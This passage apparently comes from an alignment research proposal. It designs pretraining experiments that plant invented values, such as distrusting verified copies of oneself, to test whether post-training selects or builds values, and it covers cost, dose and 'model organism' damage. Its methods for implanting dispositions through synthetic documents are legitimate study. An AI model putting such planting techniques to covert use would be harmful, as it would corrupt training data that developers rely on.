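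In another experiment, pretraining included only problems with up to 10 operations. On problems within that range, RL raised the success rate on the first attempt but not within 128 attempts. On harder problems, it raised the success rate within 128 attempts by up to 42 points, provided the RL problems were just beyond what the model could already do reliably. Zhang and colleagues argue that this explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether RL teaches anything new.

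### One value in five conditions

A suitable value for the experiment on values is that an assistant should trust a verified copy of itself no more than a verified stranger (the copy rule). An assistant following this rule checks a copy's work as carefully as a stranger's, even if this delays the job. The experiment also needs a second invented value that is about as easy to state and act on. One candidate is that the assistant should inform the people affected by a decision before it informs the person who asked for it (the notice rule). Both rules make the user wait, so researchers can measure the delay from each in minutes.

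The table shows the five conditions for the copy rule.

| Condition | What the pretraining text contains about the rule | When |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing | – |
| Concepts only | Copies, strangers, checks and delays, but no character who decides whom to trust | Throughout |
| Rare | Characters who follow the rule, in 0.01% of the text | Throughout |
| Common | Characters who follow the rule, in 0.5% of the text | Throughout |
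| Late | The same documents as in the common condition | Last tenth of pretraining |

The notice rule has the same five conditions with the roles swapped. Models that read about the copy rule read nothing about the notice rule, and vice versa, so each model also serves as the absent condition for the other rule. If the copy rule is easier to learn, it will be easier to learn in both groups of models, and averaging the results for the two rules removes the advantage. The swap also balances the side effects of training on invented documents. In the rare condition, invented documents on unrelated subjects would make up the difference in quantity.

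The concepts-only condition tests whether reading about a character who follows the rule helps, or whether reading about copies is enough. In its documents, a fixed timetable decides which work gets checked, so nobody's attitude to copies makes a difference. The documents need careful screening for characters who show such an attitude. Such characters might influence the result, because in *Story Imprinting* the Assistant adopted distinctive traits of human characters in its training stories. In the arithmetic experiment, simple examples were enough for RL to build on. If values work the same way, the concepts-only models should do about as well as the common ones, which would favour construction.

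The late condition is necessary because the evidence on timing is mixed. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites earlier findings that behaviours from pretraining are harder to remove in post-training than the reverse. Minder and colleagues got better results on moral dilemmas when they planted a character from the start. But *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) found that models forgot texts inserted only in the first quarter of pretraining and best memorised texts that came in the last quarter. Memorising a passage is quite different from learning a value, so it's hard to predict which pattern the copy rule would follow.

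Wei and colleagues also give some guidance on doses. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the pretraining text of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, repeating each text up to 256 times. The insertions made up 0.08% of a 100-billion-token corpus and did not reduce general performance. The same number of repetitions had less effect in a corpus five times as large, so it makes sense to set the dose as a share of the text. They removed 7,540 web documents that already matched the inserted texts to keep their counts accurate. Researchers testing the two rules would need to search for existing examples in the same way, which requires an open corpus.

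Some of the texts they inserted were conversations between people with assigned personas. The models memorised the conversations but performed close to chance when asked to match a username to one of ten personas. So adding characters who follow the copy rule to the text doesn't guarantee that a model will learn what such characters are like. Before post-training, researchers should give the base model the first half of a new story about one of these characters and test whether it predicts the character's later choices.

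### Post-training and measurements

Researchers would give all the models the same ordinary instruction training, followed by examples of one rule. They can copy each base model and teach each copy a different rule, so that the rules don't interfere. To compare models before and after post-training, they can ask multiple-choice questions with the options in random order and record the probability the model gives each option. This works even for a base model that can't yet hold a conversation.

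The first measurement is the number of examples a model needs before it follows the rule half the time. On the conditioning view, a character's rarity should barely change this number. If each example doubles a character's odds, a model that gives the character a weight of 1% needs about three more examples than one that gives it 8%. The experiment should therefore include very small training sets, because a comparison between 1,000 and 2,000 examples could miss the difference. A model with no such character should need many more examples, unless the rule is easy to build.

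Held-out rules test whether the model has learned more than the examples show. A copy might report a fact, submit code, grant permission, criticise a plan or ask for computing time. The pretraining documents would cover all five situations, but the post-training examples would cover only the first three. Unlike the Charter demonstrations, these examples would not mention the two held-out situations, so they couldn't teach the model to ignore them.

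Researchers would next measure how long a delay the model accepts in order to follow the rule. In the pretraining documents, characters would follow the rule if it delayed them by up to 40 minutes, but no longer. In the post-training examples, the delay would always be 5 minutes. The tests would then use delays from 5 minutes to 3 hours. If models trained on the documents stopped following the rule at around 40 minutes, and the others didn't, the limit must have come from pretraining. This would be particularly good evidence for selection, because the post-training examples never showed how much the assistant would give up for the value.

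An assistant that checks everyone's work would also seem to follow the copy rule. To exclude this, each question about a copy would be paired with one about a trusted colleague, whose work the characters in the documents and examples accept without checking. A pair of answers would count as following the rule only if the model checks the copy's work and accepts the colleague's.

The remaining measurements are how much of the disposition survives further training and how quickly it returns after a reversal. Both need some extra preparation, described below.

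### The key quantity

The effect of post-training on a model is the change in its log-odds of following the rule, measured on the held-out situations. The key quantity, D, is how much larger this effect is when the rule was present in pretraining:

D = (after − before, rule present) − (after − before, rule absent)

The table shows three hypothetical sets of results. Each cell gives the percentage of held-out questions on which the model follows the rule before and after post-training. D compares the common condition with the absent one.

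| Hypothetical result | Absent | Concepts only | Rare | Common | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 5% → 8% | 5% → 10% | 6% → 50% | 12% → 86% | 3.3 |
| Construction | 5% → 60% | 5% → 60% | 6% → 65% | 12% → 80% | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 5% → 30% | 5% → 40% | 6% → 45% | 12% → 80% | 1.3 |

The rare and common figures in the selection row come from a simple mixture of personas. One character follows the rule 95% of the time and has a weight of 1% in the rare models and 8% in the common ones. All other characters happen to follow it 5% of the time. Post-training multiplies the first character's odds by 100. The absent models hardly improve on the held-out situations because they have no such character for post-training to select.

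In the construction row, the common models end up 20 points above the absent ones because they started higher. Post-training raised the log-odds by about 3.4 in every condition. Someone who tested only the finished assistants would not see this and might conclude that post-training had drawn on a character from pretraining.

In the mixed row, post-training has an effect of 2.1 without any support from pretraining and 3.4 in the common condition, so about 60% of the effect needs no support. The effect is 0.4 larger in the concepts-only models than in the absent models, which is roughly a third of the 1.3 difference. The other two thirds depend on having read about characters who follow the rule.

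D is less reliable when a character is very rare. In the selection row, the character's odds rise by the same factor in both models, but the measured effect is 2.8 in the rare model and 3.8 in the common one. This is because other characters sometimes follow the rule by chance, which hides the rare character's early gains. Researchers should therefore fit the whole mixture to the data as well as calculate D.

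D can also be negative if the documents establish the disposition before post-training begins. In *Alignment Pretraining*, D would be about −0.5 on the article questions for the documents about aligned AIs. Pilot runs should find a dose that teaches the base model about the character but keeps the starting rate low.

### Matching models before washout training

To compare durability, researchers need models that follow the rule equally often before further training. The closest precedent is an experiment by Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026). *Similar Models Learn Differently* describes how they trained six copies of a partly pretrained 1-billion-parameter model on another 500 million tokens each, using a different kind of text for each copy. One copy trained on web pages and another on safety material, which included harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of them. After identical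 SFT, all six refused harmful requests about equally often.

Further training with DPO on general preference data then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web version but only 24.0 in the safety version. RL on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers lowered it by 16.9 and 6.1 points, respectively, although both versions learned the arithmetic equally well. Lu and colleagues call the difference between the two losses "protection", which has the same form as D. The safety version also refused more harmless requests, so it had kept a general habit of refusing. There was little sign that its answers were less harmful.

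Most of the protection disappeared when the same safety material came before a set of web text instead of after it. The protection also shrank from 9.1 points to about 0.5 when the 500 million tokens fell from 1% of earlier training to about 0.01%. This is a reason to expect the rare condition to do poorly in a durability test, even if rare characters turn out to be easy to select.

The two groups of models probably won't follow the copy rule equally often after the same post-training. Suppose the common models need 40 examples to follow it 70% of the time and the absent models need 300. Researchers could give each group the number it needs, but the extra training would favour the absent models, because models relearn a behaviour faster the longer they originally trained on it. If the common models still kept more of the disposition and recovered it sooner, support from pretraining would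 be a convincing explanation. A second comparison could give both groups 300 examples and use log-odds to allow for their different starting points.

Neutral washout training could use the greatest-common-divisor task, since it involves neither copies nor delays. Opposed training would use examples in which an assistant accepts a copy's work without checking it. In both cases, a control model that never learned the rule would receive the same further training.

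For the recovery test, opposed training would continue until every model followed the rule only 10% of the time. Researchers would then count the examples needed to return each model to 70%. If the common models needed 5 and the absent models needed 50, the common models probably recovered a character they had learned in pretraining. If both needed about 20, post-training alone had left enough of a trace to explain the recovery.

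### Cost, repeated runs and model size

The design needs nine kinds of base model, four for each rule and one whose pretraining data covers neither. Pretraining each kind three times takes 27 runs. Each run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 processor-hours for a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a run with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens should take about 530 processor-hours. All 27 would take about 14,000 processor-hours, less than one of the original runs.

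Three runs of each may still be too few to detect small differences. Suppose the effect of post-training varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. With three runs per condition, averaged over both rules, the standard error of D would be about 0.3. That is small enough to detect the 1.3 in the mixed result, but not a difference of 0.4 between the absent and concepts-only models. The repeats also have to include pretraining. Lu and colleagues used three seeds for their main comparison, but varied only the stages after pretraining.

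Models of this size may be too small to show the effect. Minder and colleagues found that planting a character early gave a large advantage on the dilemmas only at their larger scale, with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. A sensible second step would be to repeat only the common condition at that scale. The models for each rule would serve as the absent condition for the other, so six runs would be enough, using about 47,000 processor-hours in total.

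Researchers could also save money by planting several values in the same model. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments at once while pretraining models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The experiments changed 1.8% of the text, but accuracy on unrelated benchmark questions was 55.15%, compared with 55.51% for a model without them. They also took a partly trained model, briefly trained it on the data for one experiment, measured the outcomes of all the others, and found no significant interference.

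However, Bordt and Pawelczyk warn that experiments on similar behaviours may affect one another. This seems especially likely for values, because if post-training selects a character, all of that character's values may come with it. It would be safer to plant one value per model in the main experiment and try combinations later.

In one of their ten experiments, a program checked every 1,000 training steps how well the model knew certain invented facts, then adjusted how often those facts appeared in the text that followed. The same method could keep the copy rule and the notice rule equally familiar to the model, even if one needs more text than the other. The first trials could be much smaller. *LECAT* (2026) planted invented categories, such as a fast kind of object called "pezzdens", in children's stories and trained a model with only 68 million parameters on those stories. Trials with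 a model that small could show whether the documents teach the intended link, but probably not whether a model can apply a value to a new dilemma.

### Damaged models and misleading tests

Training on invented documents can harm a model in ways that look like a change of values. In June 2026, Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reported tests of "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to behave unusually. Most had less consistent preferences than the models they came from, and many followed instructions less well. Some also brought up their training documents when they weren't relevant. In one group, 15.2% of 18,584 responses mentioned an invented AI system or company from the documents, and in a sample of 300 such responses, 41% were unrelated to the prompt.

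Some of this evidence is weaker than the title suggests. Several models could no longer reason properly before answering, but one of their developers replied that the team had deliberately trained them without reasoning. Another reader pointed out that a model trained to be poetic or humorous would follow precise instructions less well. The loss of consistent preferences is a bigger problem for an experiment on values, because a model that chooses erratically will seem to have lost its values whatever it learned. Researchers should measure consistency on unrelated choices in every condition and compare it with that of the models that read about neither rule.

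The stage at which researchers train a model on the documents also matters. Adding them to a finished assistant takes less work, because nobody has to repeat its post-training, but the assistant may lose some of its ability to hold a conversation. Post-training has also already shaped its character, so the experiment could not isolate the contribution of pretraining. Finished assistants are still useful for pilot tests. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, which ends with practical advice on designing such experiments, recommends trying the documents on a public assistant first. The researchers did not do this at the start, and say they lost time and computing power as a result.

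They also recommend measuring what a model prefers before it learns the invented rules. In the shipping world, they adjusted the prices until the control model chose roughly evenly between the Charter and profit. Adjusting delays could serve the same purpose for the copy rule, since a test on which every model checks the copy would be useless. Their first version of the Charter did not settle every case, and models chose the cheapest crew when it gave no answer, which made the two motives hard to tell apart. They suggest writing easy test cases in advance to catch such problems. For the copy rule, one case might offer a free and instant check. A model that declines even that check has not learned the rule, even if it can describe the rule well.

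Measurements inside the network need more caution. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models with seven methods and found that the training method strongly affected how easily interpretability tools could find the trained behaviour. Large differences remained after they controlled for how strongly each model showed the behaviour. If a tool found the copy rule more easily in the late models than in the common ones, the order of training might explain this, rather than a difference in what the models value.

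### Whether invented values can tell us about honesty

One objection is that nobody cares about the copy rule, so we would learn little about honesty or care from the experiment. This is partly right, because honesty appears in almost every kind of text and is connected with many subjects, such as friendship, law and science, whereas the copy rule would appear only in a few hundred million tokens of invented documents. Pretraining may therefore support honesty in ways that no planted value can reproduce, so a low D for the copy rule would not show that post-training builds honesty from nothing.

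A result from the condition without pretraining support would be easier to apply. If post-training alone produced a copy rule that the model followed in the held-out situations, kept following when it had to give up more to do so, and retained after further training, that would prove post-training can build at least one robust value. Failure would be less conclusive, because post-training might still succeed with a larger model or better examples.

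The copy rule also resembles some of the values developers need more closely than honesty does. AI systems increasingly work in teams that include copies of the same model, and if team members accept one another's work unchecked, they could repeat a single mistake many times. For values that human writing rarely covers, an invented rule with little pretraining support may be a better guide than a virtue people have written about for thousands of years.

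Researchers can't test honesty without pretraining support, since removing every honest character would remove most of human writing. But they can add to what is there, as Minder and colleagues did when they planted a character who cares about truthfulness. A follow-up could add different amounts of such text, give all the models the same training in honesty, and measure how much each amount increases the training's effect. If extra text about honesty makes little difference but the same amount about the copy rule makes a large one, ordinary text probably already supplies enough honest characters. If extra text affects both in the same way, the invented rule is a better model of real values than it looks.
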